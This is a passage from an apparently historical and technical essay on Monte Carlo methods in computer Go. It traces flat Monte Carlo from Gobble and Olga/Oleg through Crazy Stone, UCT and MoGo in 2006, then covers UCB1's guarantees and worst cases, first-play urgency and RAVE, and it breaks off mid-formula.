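Brügmann tested Gobble in 20 games on the 9×9 board against an old public version of Many Faces of Go, which Fotland rated at 16 kyu. The simpler version of Gobble needed three handicap stones to have a chance, and the second was about one stone better. Brügmann estimated the second version at 25 kyu, somewhat better than a human beginner. This implies that two stones made up for nine grades, or four to five grades each, far more than on the full board. The estimate is a rough guess based on few games against a single opponent, and Brügmann said the exact number was unimportant. He cared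 more that a program with almost no Go knowledge could keep groups alive and kill some of its opponent's.

### Olga and Oleg

Ten years later Bruno Bouzy, who wrote Indigo, and Bernard Helmstetter tested these ideas one by one. Their paper, *Monte-Carlo Go Developments*, starts from Abramson's method in its plainest form. The program plays a fixed number of random games after each legal move and chooses the move with the best average score. This is called flat Monte Carlo because the program builds no tree of further moves beneath the candidates. Bouzy wrote Olga, and Helmstetter wrote Oleg, which used GNU Go's efficient board code. On a 2 GHz computer, Olga played 7,000 random 9×9 games a second and Oleg 10,000.

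The program Olga took more than two hours to play a 9×9 game when it ran 10,000 random games after every legal move. One way to save time was progressive pruning. After at least 100 random games for each move, the program dropped any move whose average plus a margin for chance was below the best move's average minus the same margin. The narrowest margin cut the time to ten minutes. With wider margins, the program scored 5.6 to 9 points better per game but took 35 to 150 minutes.

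All-moves-as-first was faster still, at five minutes per game, but it weakened the program more. Olga with the plain method beat the all-moves-as-first version by an average of 13.7 points, and the pruning version beat the all-moves-as-first version by 4. Each test consisted of 100 games, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points.

Bouzy and Helmstetter explain why the shortcut makes a program play worse. A move that captures stones early in the game may be worthless forty moves later, but the shortcut averages the two cases together. Also, each side takes a given point in about half of the random games, so the method compares Black playing there with White playing there. This comparison is misleading when a point is good for one side and useless or harmful for the other.

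Simulated annealing was of little use in the Go program Oleg. Oleg played better when its random games favoured moves with good averages, but a constant degree of preference did about as well as one that rose during the search. The annealed version won by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error, and there was no sign that annealing helped the program read out tactical sequences.

Bouzy and Helmstetter then played Olga and Oleg on the 9×9 board against the 2002 version of Indigo and against GNU Go 3.2. Oleg beat Indigo by 4.9 points on average, while Olga lost to it by 1.8, a margin that could easily be chance. GNU Go beat Olga by 33.7 points and Oleg by 31.5, on a board of only 81 points. Bouzy and Helmstetter concluded that their programs matched Indigo. That is fair for the direct games, but Indigo lost to GNU Go by only 8.7 points. The programs did much worse on larger boards.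 Olga lost to Indigo by 17 points on 13×13, and Oleg lost seven full-board games to GNU Go by an average of 83, even with 50,000 random games per move and about three hours per game. Oleg typically built one big connected group in the centre while GNU Go took the sides.

### Why flat Monte Carlo stops improving

The gains from extra random games shrank quickly. Oleg with 10,000 random games per move beat Oleg with 1,000 by 12.7 points, but going from 10,000 to 100,000 gained only 3.2. This is partly because once the error in the average score is smaller than the real differences between moves, reducing it further changes few decisions. The result of one random game has a standard deviation of about 45 points, so the average of N games has an error of about 45/√N, which is 1.4 points for 1,000 games and 0.45 for 10,000.

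Flat Monte Carlo would still choose wrong moves if there were no sampling error. Suppose Black must choose between two moves, A and B. After A, White has ten replies, only one of which wins for White. Random play chooses each reply equally often, so Black wins 90% of the playouts, although a competent opponent would always find the winning reply. After B, Black can win against any reply, but Black also moves at random in the playouts and wins only 70% of them. The program therefore plays A.

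More playouts make this mistake more likely. With ten playouts per move and ties broken by coin toss, the program chooses B by luck about one time in eight, and with a thousand per move it almost never does.

In its games, Gobble kept playing threats that any attentive opponent would answer, because the random opponent in its playouts sometimes failed to answer them. Brügmann thought these pointless threats were the most important reason for its losses in the endgame. He expected his algorithm at best "to play perfect games against a specified, dumb opponent".

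Abramson measured how often the move with the best average was wrong in small games. He counted every possible ending, so his averages were exact, as if he had run an infinite number of playouts. In tic-tac-toe the move was wrong in 676 of the 35,859 positions where a mistake was possible, or about 2%. In Othello on a 4×4 board it was wrong in 1,632 of 6,632, or about a quarter. The standard evaluation functions of the time made more mistakes in both games. However, Abramson's proof that the method chooses the best move covered only simplified trees in which every branch has the same shape.

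Looking at White's replies separately would solve the example above, since the program would find that one of them wins. Bouzy and Helmstetter tried this by starting random games after each pair of moves, giving each Black move the value of White's best reply, and choosing the move with the highest value. The deeper versions did slightly worse than the shallow ones, by 2.1 points for Olga and 2.4 for Oleg, although both differences are within the margin of error. Olga's test was not quite fair, because the deeper version had to use all-moves-as-first to finish in reasonable time and the shallow version did not. But Oleg's shallow version already used all-moves-as-first, and its deeper version did no better.

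Their explanation is that the method must estimate thousands of averages instead of 81, and that the best of many uncertain values tends to be overrated, as in the hand-written programs. Taking White's best reply therefore makes Black's moves look worse than they are, and then choosing Black's best move adds an error in the opposite direction.

### Go knowledge inside the random games

A less random opponent also reduces the problem. In the example, suppose the program gives each of White's replies a weight and chooses among them with probability proportional to weight. If the winning reply has weight 9 and each of the others has weight 1, the program chooses the winning reply half the time. Move A then scores 50%, and the program correctly prefers B. But if a poor rule for setting the weights gives the winning reply almost no chance, A looks even better than before.

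Brügmann had suggested letting patterns guide the random games, and Bouzy and Helmstetter planned to do the same. Bouzy did this work on Indigo, which was good at local fighting but judged the whole board poorly because it split the position into separate problems, while Olga and Oleg scored the whole board at once but blundered in tactics. Researchers first set the pattern weights by hand and later had programs learn them automatically.

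Bouzy conceded that a Monte Carlo evaluation took much more time than one calculated from Go knowledge. He thought the extra time was worthwhile because random games end in positions that are easy to score and still represent the current position well. Indigo, a program built on years of hand-written knowledge, therefore adopted random games but kept much of that knowledge.

### Why it took until 2006

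Brügmann dated his paper October 1993. The tests of Olga and Oleg followed about ten years later, and Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. The researchers themselves most often attributed the delay to slow computers. Brügmann calculated that measuring a move's value to within one point could take 10,000 games, but he could run only a few hundred. Bouzy and Helmstetter wrote that the "ever-increasing" power of computers had made Abramson's model usable in Go.

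| | Gobble, 1993 | Oleg, about 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | PC with a 286 processor | 2 GHz |
| Random 9×9 games per second | roughly 10 | 10,000, or 2,000 when favouring good moves |
| Random games per move | 500 to 1,000 (simple version); 2,000 to 4,000 (second version) | 10,000 |
| Time per move | about a minute or several | about 1 second with plain random games |

The difference in speed is partly due to Brügmann's use of a PC. By his account, an IBM workstation of the time ran several hundred games in a few seconds, or roughly a hundred a second. Oleg played plain random games about a hundred times faster than that, and games that favoured good moves, which are closer to Gobble's, about twenty times faster. Someone with a workstation in 1993 could have played 10,000 games per move by waiting a minute or two.

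Testing was a more serious obstacle. Each game in the depth-two experiment took two hours, so 100 games would take one 2 GHz computer more than eight days, and a computer a hundredth as fast more than two years. Brügmann had time for only twenty games, apart from a few he used to set the program's parameters. He could hardly have learned from so few games which parts of his method mattered. It took 100-game matches to show that annealing, his central idea, contributed almost nothing.

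Brügmann's paper probably also had few readers. He wrote it for the magazine *Computer Go*, and Bouzy and Helmstetter cite it as a file on an FTP server. Publication in a well-known journal did not guarantee attention either, since Brügmann does not cite Abramson's 1990 article. But Bouzy and Cazenave's 2001 survey described Monte Carlo Go as surprisingly effective on small boards, so at least some specialists knew of it two years before the experiments with Olga and Oleg.

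Respect for expert knowledge is harder to document as a cause. Brügmann expected his idea to sound ridiculous at first, and Bouzy and Helmstetter remarked that random sampling seems less natural in a game where both players can see everything than in poker or Scrabble. Even Brügmann soon added an influence function and a library of patterns to Gobble. But programmers who relied on knowledge and wanted to win tournaments also had good reason to keep their methods, because in 2003 the best Monte Carlo programs still lost to GNU Go by more than 30 points on the small board and by 83 on the large one.

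The remaining explanation is that nobody knew how to combine random games with a tree search. Brügmann came close in 1993. He proposed storing the average value of a move after one particular earlier move, then after two, and so on, and noted that in the limit this becomes a complete tree search. He postponed it because each additional earlier move requires many more random games. He also knew of work by Andrei Grigoriev, who had grown game trees at random for the simpler board games gomoku and renju and suggested doing the same in Go. Brügmann guessed that the Go tree was too large for this, but said he would not mind being proved wrong.

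Bouzy and Helmstetter were more definite, writing that global tree search "is not possible in Go" and recommending statistical search instead. Bouzy nevertheless kept trying to combine the two methods. His *Associating Shallow and Selective Global Tree Search with Monte Carlo* describes an algorithm that deepens a small tree step by step, starts random games at its end points, and prunes weak moves until one move at the top proves better than the rest. Inside the tree, the algorithm still takes the best value for each side, the rule that amplified the errors in the depth-two experiment.

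For the last three years of the delay, this explanation fits better than slow hardware. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would have become about three times faster between 2003 and 2006, and even a tenfold increase in random games had improved Oleg by only about three points. The two causes are harder to separate in the first ten years, because the slow computers of 1993 also prevented experiments that might have led to the idea sooner. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Rémi Coulom stopped treating tree search and random games as separate phases. In his method, a position's value starts as the average of its random games and moves gradually towards the value of the best move as the number of games grows.

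## How Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006 and how it works

Coulom built his method into Crazy Stone, a program for the 9×9 board. Crazy Stone won the tenth KGS computer Go tournament and then the gold medal at the 11th Computer Olympiad in Turin. computer-go.info dates the KGS tournament to 8 January 2006 and the Olympiad to the last week of May. Accounts differ on which tournament it won first because Coulom's abstract exists in two versions. The copy on his website names the KGS tournament, and the one he deposited in the French archive HAL in November 2006 names the Olympiad.

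Crazy Stone narrowly won the January tournament, in which nine programs played six rounds. It tied with GNU Go on wins and finished ahead on the tie-break. It was in a lost position in its last game until its opponent, GoWind, destroyed one of its own eyes. Coulom thought luck was probably one of the main factors in the win.

### Three groups in nine months

Coulom, who worked in Lille, thanked Bouzy and Guillaume Chaslot for introducing him to Monte Carlo Go, but the closest model for his algorithm came from outside the game. In early 2005 Hyeong Soo Chang, Michael Fu, Jiaqiao Hu and Steven Marcus had published a sampling method in the journal *Operations Research* for Markov decision processes, which represent sequences of decisions with partly random outcomes. Their method ran simulations through a tree of decisions, ran more of them on the options that had done well, and used the average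 result as the value of each position. Coulom called his own approach similar and claimed that his main improvement was a better way of passing results up the tree. He presented his paper in Turin between 29 and 31 May 2006, in the same week as the Olympiad.

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in Budapest, reached a similar algorithm, which they called UCT, from the theory of repeated choices. They presented it in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006) at a machine learning conference held in Berlin from 18 to 22 September. The abstract presents UCT as a planning method for large Markov decision problems, with a proof that it finds the right answer given enough simulations, and does not mention Go. Crazy Stone did not grow out of UCT, since it had been winning since January and Coulom's paper does not cite theirs.

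MoGo combined UCT with Crazy Stone's tree search. According to computer-go.info, it began during an internship by Yizao Wang, who worked with Sylvain Gelly, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud. *Sixteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2006) records that MoGo played its first tournament in early July 2006. UCT was published at the Berlin conference about eleven weeks later, so the group must have known about it before then. How they learned of it is not documented, but Wang and Gelly, in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, cite an unpublished 2006 working paper by Kocsis, Szepesvári and a third colleague. They also say that MoGo uses Crazy Stone's tree structure, and they thank Coulom for sharing his experience. The group's research report, *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go*, claims only that MoGo was the first Go program to use UCT, which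 nobody seems to have disputed.

### One playout in four steps

Crazy Stone and MoGo both keep a tree of positions in memory. Each stored position, or node, carries a count of the playouts that have passed through it and a running total of their results. The program then repeats the same cycle for as long as it has time:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program chooses a move by a rule that weighs how well each move has done against how often the program has tried it. It does the same at the next position, and so on, until it reaches a position that is not in the tree.
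2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree.
3. Playout. It finishes the game from there with random or partly random moves and counts the score. It does not store these later positions.
4. Backup. It adds the result to every stored position along the path. A win for Black raises the average of the Black moves on the path and lowers that of the White ones.

When time runs out, the program plays a move from the root, usually the one with the most playouts. Coulom's method saves memory by storing only one new position per cycle. Wang and Gelly adopted it because UCT as Kocsis and Szepesvári published it creates many more nodes for the same number of simulations.

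MoGo recorded only whether a playout won or lost, while the 2006 version of Crazy Stone averaged the margin of victory. Wang and Gelly found that using only wins and losses was much more robust. Under this scoring, a program gains nothing by risking a won game for a few more points.

### Choosing with UCB1

The selection rule has to solve a problem that statisticians describe with slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates, and every coin spent on learning about a poor machine is a coin not spent on the best one. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published UCB1 as a solution in 2002. It gives each option the score

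wins/visits + c·√(ln N / visits)

and picks the highest. N is the number of trials of all the options together, and c sets the size of the bonus for options with few trials. In the original rule c is √2, about 1.41.

Suppose Black has three moves and the program has run 100 playouts.

| Move | Wins | Playouts | Share of wins | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
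| B | 14 | 30 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.02 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.46 |

The next playout goes to move C, although A has won more often, because ten playouts are too few to judge C. If C keeps winning half its games, it receives 24 more playouts in a row before its score falls below B's. With c set to zero, the program would choose A every time until A's average dropped below 0.50. If C had been unlucky in its first ten games, the program might never run enough playouts to show it.

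UCT applies this rule at every node of the tree, from the point of view of the player to move there. MoGo used a variant, from the same 2002 paper, whose multiplier is at most 0.5. In the example this gives A 0.74, B 0.66 and C 0.84, so the program still tries C next but would return to A much sooner.

UCB1 also requires one trial of every option before it compares any of them, which takes 300 playouts in a position with 300 legal moves. MoGo gave untried moves a fixed score of about 1 instead, so a move that kept winning could receive a second and third playout before the others had their first. Gelly, Wang and colleagues (2006) reported a gain of 50 Elo points from this change in *MoGo*.

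### From the average to the best reply

Flat Monte Carlo chose Black's move A because A won 90% of its random playouts and the sound move B won only 70%, even though one of White's ten replies to A wins for White. UCT behaves differently in the same position. For simplicity, suppose that White wins every playout after the winning reply, Black wins every playout after the other nine, and c is √2.

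The first ten playouts try each of White's replies once, and Black wins nine. White's winning reply now has the best score at that node, so the next three playouts go there and Black's share of wins falls to 9 out of 13. By then the bonuses of the other nine replies have grown enough that the search tries each of them again, and Black's share rises to 18 out of 22. The search then returns to the winning reply for six playouts and continues to alternate in this way.

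| Playouts after move A | Through White's winning reply | Through the other nine | Black's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 13 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 22 | 4 | 18 | 82% |
| 28 | 10 | 18 | 64% |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 99 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9,847 | 153 | 1.5% |

From the 39th playout onwards A stays below 70%, so the program prefers B. The program only averages playouts, but a growing share of them pass through White's best reply. It never copies the value of the best reply upwards, the step that amplified the errors in Bouzy and Helmstetter's experiment with pairs of moves. In a real game the shift towards the best reply takes far longer, because the playouts after that reply are random too and it may at first win only slightly more often than the others.

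Coulom thought a plain average was too slow. He took 1,500 positions from games that Crazy Stone had played against itself and measured how far different estimates were from the value after twice as many playouts. With 128 playouts, the average was typically off by 6.4 points and the value of the best-looking move by 41.7, because that move was usually the luckiest one. With 262,144 playouts, the value of the best-looking move was the more accurate, with an error of 1.49 points against 1.85 for the average. Crazy Stone therefore mixed the average with the value of the most-tried move. The mixture did at least as well as either at every number of playouts Coulom tested, although the reference value was itself calculated with the mixture, which must have helped it.

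Coulom also devised Crazy Stone's selection rule, which picked moves at random, each with a probability roughly proportional to its chance of being better than the current best. If a move trails the best one by 5 points and both estimates have a standard error of 3 points, it gets about one playout for every seven that the best move gets. If the standard errors are 1 point, it gets about one for every 400, plus a small allowance that keeps every move's probability above zero.

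Neither refinement was essential. MoGo backed up a plain average and overtook Crazy Stone on the small board within months. In 2007, Coulom's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* explained the tree search with the UCB formula and the average outcome.

### Why it suited Go

The method needs no evaluation function, because every playout ends in a position that is easy to score. The first version of MoGo was programmed with little more than the rules, a ban on filling its own eyes and a preference for capturing stones. Crazy Stone's playouts gave priority to capturing and rescuing stones with one liberty left.

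Every playout also improves the answer, and the program can stop after any of them. An alpha-beta search that runs out of time may not have looked at some of the moves at the root. Earlier Monte Carlo programs that cut weak moves to save time could permanently discard a good move after a few unlucky playouts. Coulom thought this excessive pruning caused Indigo's tactical errors, which Crazy Stone exploited. Monte Carlo tree search gives a bad-looking move fewer playouts, but can give it more if its results improve.

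The programs also got stronger when they had more time. Crazy Stone scored 25% against GNU Go with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. Coulom calls his margins of 4 to 5 percentage points 95% intervals, but for matches of 100 games they are single standard errors, so this trend alone could be due to chance. MoGo's tests are stronger evidence. With purely random playouts, it scored 26% against GNU Go at 5 seconds a move, 42% at 20 seconds and 51.5% at 60, the last two over 500 and 400 games. Both programs gained roughly 50 Elo points for each doubling of time, about half of what Grace took as typical, though her figure comes from programs playing against themselves.

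Faster computers could now make Go programs stronger, and the new programs could hardly have competed without them. GNU Go spent about 22 seconds on an entire game, while Crazy Stone spent more than forty times as long and still lost most of their games.

More computing explains only a small part of the advance over flat Monte Carlo. A log from four days after the first tournament win, remi-coulom.fr's *Crazy Stone:0003-11* (2006), shows Crazy Stone losing 100 games to GNU Go by an average of 7.8 points. Around 2003 Oleg, a flat Monte Carlo program, had lost to an older GNU Go by 31.5. Crazy Stone used about ten seconds a move, enough for perhaps 180,000 playouts at the speed Coulom gives, against Oleg's 10,000. But Oleg had gained only about three points from a tenfold increase in playouts. Most of the remaining twenty points must come from the tree and the better playouts, though the two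 matches don't show how much each contributed.

Crazy Stone was still weak at deep tactics. It lost to GNU Go mostly through ladders (chases in which a group runs across the board one step ahead of capture), long races between two groups to capture each other, and an edge move called the monkey jump. These require an exact sequence of many moves, which random play seldom finds. Crazy Stone won games through better judgement of the whole board.

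### Ratings and tournaments, 2006 and 2007

Gelly and colleagues list MoGo's ratings on the 9×9 server CGOS as 1650 in July 2006, 1920 at the start of August, 2000 at the end of August and 2200 in November. If GNU Go stood at 1800, MoGo started about 150 points below it and finished 400 above. The initial gap agrees well with the 26% score at five seconds a move, which implies a difference of 180 points.

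About 420 of these 550 points can be traced to specific changes, though this sum is rough because it adds gains against different opponents. At a constant 70,000 playouts per move, changes to the way MoGo chose its random moves raised its score against GNU Go from 47% to 81%, or about 270 Elo points. The fixed score for untried moves added 50. Wang and Gelly credit another 100, about a quarter of the 420, to running on four processors instead of one.

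Tournaments on the small board followed a similar course. Crazy Stone won the Olympiad in May 2006 against ten other programs. According to Wang and Gelly, it beat Aya and Go Intellect, which had taken silver and gold a year earlier (*10th Computer Olympiad, Go (9x9)*). In July it won all eight of its games in MoGo's first tournament, where MoGo lost its opening game to antbot9x9. In October MoGo finished ahead of GNU Go only on the tie-break, after each won eight of ten rounds. MoGo lost to Valkyria in a game where two groups were racing to capture each other. According to *Nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2006), MoGo could have won by filling any one of three points, but it played elsewhere.

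The change took about a year longer on the full 19×19 board. Coulom had written that a global tree search "does not seem reasonable" for that size, but in September 2006 Crazy Stone beat five opponents to win the less restricted division of a 19×19 KGS event. GNU Go won the main division. Four weeks later KCC Igo won the Gifu Challenge, which had 17 entrants. In December MoGo came second to Aya in a KGS tournament, with as many wins as GNU Go (*Twenty-first KGS Computer Go Tournament*, 2006).

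Later that month the KGS organiser held a tournament that gave each program almost twelve hours per game. According to *First KGS Slow Computer Go Tournament* (2006), this was to let Monte Carlo programs show what they could do on the large board with enough time. MoGo won. In March 2007 it won both divisions of a regular 19×19 tournament, and in June it won all seven of its games at the Olympiad in Amsterdam. Crazy Stone came second there with six wins, and GNU Go came third with five, losing only to MoGo and Crazy Stone (*12th Computer Olympiad, Go*). GNU Go still won both divisions of a small KGS event on the full board that September. In December Crazy Stone won both KGS divisions and the first UEC Cup in Tokyo, which had 27 entrants.

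### How fast other programmers followed

Bouzy's Indigo had won bronze medals by combining Go knowledge with random games. Within a year of UCT's publication, it competed in the 2007 Olympiad as a "UCT program", according to its entry in a tournament database, *Indigo*. It finished near the bottom on 19×19, winning one game out of seven, and scored ten points out of 18 on 9×9.

Wang and Gelly wrote that a growing number of top programs used UCT, and according to the MoGo page at its laboratory, LRI, most of the top 9×9 programs did. GNU Go, the best-known program built on hand-written knowledge, also gained a Monte Carlo mode. Its manual lists a setting for this mode that imitates early MoGo's playouts, based on the MoGo group's research report.

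That setting helps explain the speed. The leading programmers of the 1990s had kept their algorithms secret, while the MoGo group published pseudocode and drawings of its patterns, and Coulom described his rules for random moves in an appendix. The core of the method is also short. Wang and Gelly's listing of UCT is 28 lines long, and a programmer who already had a fast routine for random games could try it very quickly.

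### How large the jump was

Elo ratings on 9×9 are fairly well documented, but no agreed scale converts them to grades. MoGo's 400-point lead over GNU Go in November 2006 would equal nearly three grades at the 150 points per stone in Fotland's test, which used the full board. Games against people suggest a much larger gap. Rimmel and Teytaud report that MoGo beat Guo Juan, a professional 5 dan, in a 2007 blitz game with ten minutes a side, and Catalin Taranu, another 5 dan, at long time limits in 2008. In NCF's *Supercomputer beats Go pro* (2008), the MoGo team counts the 2008 win, not the 2007 one, as the first against a professional. Gelly and Silver claim master level in the title of their 2008 paper, *Achieving Master Level Play in 9 x 9 Computer Go*.

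Under Wedd's rules, a professional 5 dan is an amateur 7⅔ dan, about seventeen grades above the 10 kyu that Gelly and colleagues gave the strongest programs of 2006. That gap may overstate the programs' improvement, because single wins do not prove equal strength and the 10 kyu rating applies to the full board. Subtracting five grades for both uncertainties still leaves a gain of more than ten grades by 2008. For the end of 2006, only the Elo figure is reliable.

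On 19×19, tree search brought almost no improvement in 2006 at ordinary time limits, judging by MoGo's second place behind Aya in December. It had taken the lead by the tournaments of 2007, but one game against each opponent is too few to measure that lead in stones. The next result that allows an estimate is MoGo's win over Myungwan Kim in August 2008 with a nine-stone handicap, which implies a strength of about 1 kyu or 1 dan. That is a gain of nine or ten grades in two years if measured from 10 kyu, or about five if measured from the 5 or 6 kyu of HandTalk's last Ing prize. MoGo was running on part of the supercomputer Huygens for the 2008 game.

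## How much of UCT's success came from bandit theory

Crazy Stone and MoGo built the same kind of search tree but used different rules to choose moves within it. Coulom designed Crazy Stone's rule himself, while MoGo's came from bandit theory, where it already had a proof. Both programs won tournaments, so it is an open question whether bandit theory caused the advance or was merely available at the time.

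### What UCB1 guarantees

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines. In its standard form, each machine ("arm") has a fixed average payout between 0 and 1, and each play is an independent draw. The gambler's regret after n plays is how much he can expect to have lost by not always playing the best machine. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that, for a large class of payouts, no strategy can make regret grow more slowly than the logarithm of n. UCB1 matches that rate up to a constant factor.

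The bonus in UCB1 works as a margin of error. After t total plays, a machine that has been played s times has a bonus of √(2 ln t / s). The chance that its true average is more than one bonus above its measured average is at most 1/t⁴, and the same limit holds for being more than one bonus below. As long as neither happens, the gambler chooses a machine that is worse than the best by Δ only while twice its bonus exceeds Δ. He therefore plays it at most about 8 ln t / Δ² times. For a gap of 0.1, this limit is about 7,400 plays out of 10,000 and about 11,000 out of a million, so it grows by only about half when the total number of plays grows a hundredfold.

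### What Kocsis and Szepesvári proved and tested

UCT treats every position in the tree as a separate bandit. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for a game of fixed depth D and with the exploration bonus multiplied by D, the error in the root's average after n playouts shrinks at least as fast as (log n)/n. They also proved that the chance of preferring a wrong move at the root falls to zero as n grows.

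The argument in "Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning" works upwards from the bottom of the tree. Choosing a move in the deepest positions is an ordinary bandit problem. One level up, the results drift as the choices below improve, but the drift fades quickly enough for a somewhat larger margin of error to hold. The same reasoning then covers each higher level in turn. For lack of space, the paper omits most of the proofs and only sketches the proof of the main theorem.

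The guarantee is very weak at any number of playouts a computer can run. Their bound on the chance of a wrong choice is proportional to

(1/n)^(ρ/2 · (Δ/36)²),

where Δ is the gap between the two best moves and ρ is a constant whose value they do not give. If ρ is 1 and Δ is 0.1, halving the bound takes about 10^78,000 times as many playouts. The real error rate may fall much faster, but the theorem does not show that it does.

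They tested UCT on random game trees and a sailing problem, but not on Go. In the game trees, each move carried a hidden number and the sum of these numbers decided the winner, as a model of games such as Go where the players count up the final board. They compared UCT with alpha-beta search, flat Monte Carlo, and a Monte Carlo search that backed up the best value, on 200 trees with 200 runs each. UCT found the right move after about as many evaluated endings as alpha-beta, and for both the number grew roughly as the square root of the size of the tree. Flat Monte Carlo's error rate levelled off while still substantial. In the sailing problem, which involved steering a boat across a grid in changing wind, UCT needed far fewer samples than two earlier planning methods.

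Kocsis and Szepesvári did not use the theorem's bonus in either of their tests. They made the bonus smaller with depth in the random trees and multiplied it by 10 in the sailing problem, which lay outside their theory. Full convergence could not have made MoGo strong either. Bouzy and Cazenave put the 9×9 game tree at about 10^85, and even the square root of that is more than 10^42 playouts.

### Averages that drift

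In a tree, the results at a position depend on which replies the search currently prefers, so they are not independent draws from a fixed average. Wang and Gelly called this obvious. The move in the earlier example, which loses only to one white reply, averaged 90% after ten playouts and 1.5% after 10,000. A slot machine with a true average of 1.5% would almost never pay out on nine of ten plays, so a margin of error calculated from those first ten results is meaningless.

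When a bad move looks good at first, the search keeps visiting it until it finds the refuting reply, which corrects the mistake. A good move that looks bad at first is more of a problem. The search seldom visits it, so the play below it improves slowly and its average stays low.

The gambler's problem also differs from the Go program's because he loses money on every bad play, whereas only the program's final choice of move matters. Gelly and Silver (2011) point out in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* that exploration carries no real penalty during a search. A program that must decide between two nearly equal moves would do best to divide its playouts between them, but UCB1 sends more and more of them to the current leader. In their position paper *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for planning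 one decision at a time.

### The worst case

Rémi Munos, one of the researchers behind MoGo, soon helped to show how badly the drift can mislead UCT. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree like a corridor with D junctions. At each junction the program either leaves by a side door or continues. If D is 5, the side doors give rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and only a program that passes all five receives 1.

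To reach the end for the first time, the program must give walking on a score at least as high as leaving at every junction. But everything it has found further along pays less than the side door, so the average for walking on is lower by at least 1/D, and the bonus has to make up the difference. If P playouts have reached a junction and W of them walked on, this requires

√(2 ln P / W) ≥ 1/D, or P ≥ e^(W/2D²).

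Walking on has also had no more playouts than leaving, so P is at least twice W. In a corridor of 16 junctions, the number of playouts doubles with each step back from the far end, reaching 8,192 at the third junction. The second junction then needs e^16 playouts, about 8.9 million, and the entrance needs more than 10^7,500. Trying every path in a two-way tree of that depth takes 65,536 playouts.

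The original proof contained an oversight for payoffs limited to the range from 0 to 1. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected it and extended the result to the selection rule DeepMind later used in AlphaGo, assuming the program initially favours neither move. For a corridor of 20, the paper gives a minimum of more than 10^200 playouts, but its formula uses base-2 logarithms, which give 2^256, or about 10^77. That is still far more than the million paths of an exhaustive search.

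These results are a good reason not to credit UCT's success to its guarantee, but we can infer little from them about how well it plays Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with a rule that also has a terrible worst case. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) also argues that worst-case analyses in general do not explain why UCT works in Go with the playouts available in a game. It instead studies small trees with a two-move win planted in them, and replaces UCB1 with a rule that explores at a fixed rate to keep the mathematics manageable.

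Go has positions that resemble the corridor, such as a sacrifice that works only after a long exact sequence. Crazy Stone's trouble with ladders and long capturing races was probably of this kind. But protecting a program against the worst case would weaken its search too much in other positions. Coquelin and Munos proposed a safe version of UCT whose bonus grows with the depth still to be searched. In a tree of depth 20, this multiplies the bonus at the root by about 77 million. The averages hardly matter next to a bonus of that size, so the program would divide its playouts almost evenly, as flat Monte Carlo does.

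### The exploration constant and first-play urgency

Go programmers made the bonus smaller instead. To see why, suppose a program runs 3,000 playouts on a 9×9 board with 81 legal moves, where one move wins 60% of its playouts and each of the others wins 50%. If we ignore chance and drift, the constant c that multiplies the bonus determines how the playouts are divided among the moves.

| Constant c | Playouts for the best move | Playouts for each other move |
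|---|---|---|
| √2 (UCB1) | 51 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 2,430 | 7 |

With the textbook constant, the search spreads its playouts almost evenly across moves. It would eventually concentrate on the better ones, but a program that has to move after 3,000 playouts stops before that happens. A small constant has a different drawback. The win rate of a move tried seven times has a standard error of about 19 percentage points, so a good move can easily look worse than it is.

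Wang and Gelly chose the variant UCB1-TUNED for MoGo because it had done better in experiments. The constant that scales its margin of error is at most 0.5, and lower for a move whose results vary little. At 0.5, the bound on the chance that a margin of error fails rises from UCB1's 1/t⁴ to 1/√t. After 10,000 plays, that is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10^16. The proof for UCB1 adds up these bounds over all plays, so it does not work at 0.5, where the sum grows without limit.

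Go programmers call MoGo's fixed score for untried moves first-play urgency. If this score is 1, a move that wins three of its first four playouts has an average of 0.75 and a bonus of about 0.29, so it scores 1.04 and gets a fifth playout. If it loses that one, its score falls to 0.88 and the program turns to an untried move.

Below the root, the fixed score matters more than its measured gain of 50 Elo points might suggest. With 3,000 playouts spread over 81 moves, a position one move down receives about 37 on average but has 80 legal moves. Under the original rule, most such positions would never finish their first round of trials, so the program would never use the UCB1 formula there. On the full board, with 361 moves at the start, even 100,000 playouts would be too few for the typical position one move down to finish its first round.

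*Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (Gelly and Silver, 2007) went further, replacing the fixed score with an initial estimate that a program had learned by playing against itself. This estimate was given the weight of 50 playouts. Go programs play better when they start with some knowledge of the arms, whereas bandit theory assumes none.

### RAVE

Their larger improvement was RAVE (rapid action value estimation), which brought Brügmann's all-moves-as-first idea into the tree by keeping a separate set of averages at every position. After each playout, for each position on its path, the program credits the result to every move the player whose turn it was made from then on, including the random moves after the tree ended. If several stones were played on the same point, only the first counts.

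Each move at a position therefore has two averages. Q covers the playouts in which the player made the move at once, and Q_RAVE covers those in which the player made it at any later point as well. The program combines them as

value = (1 − β)·Q + β·Q_RAVE, with β = √(k / (3N + k)),

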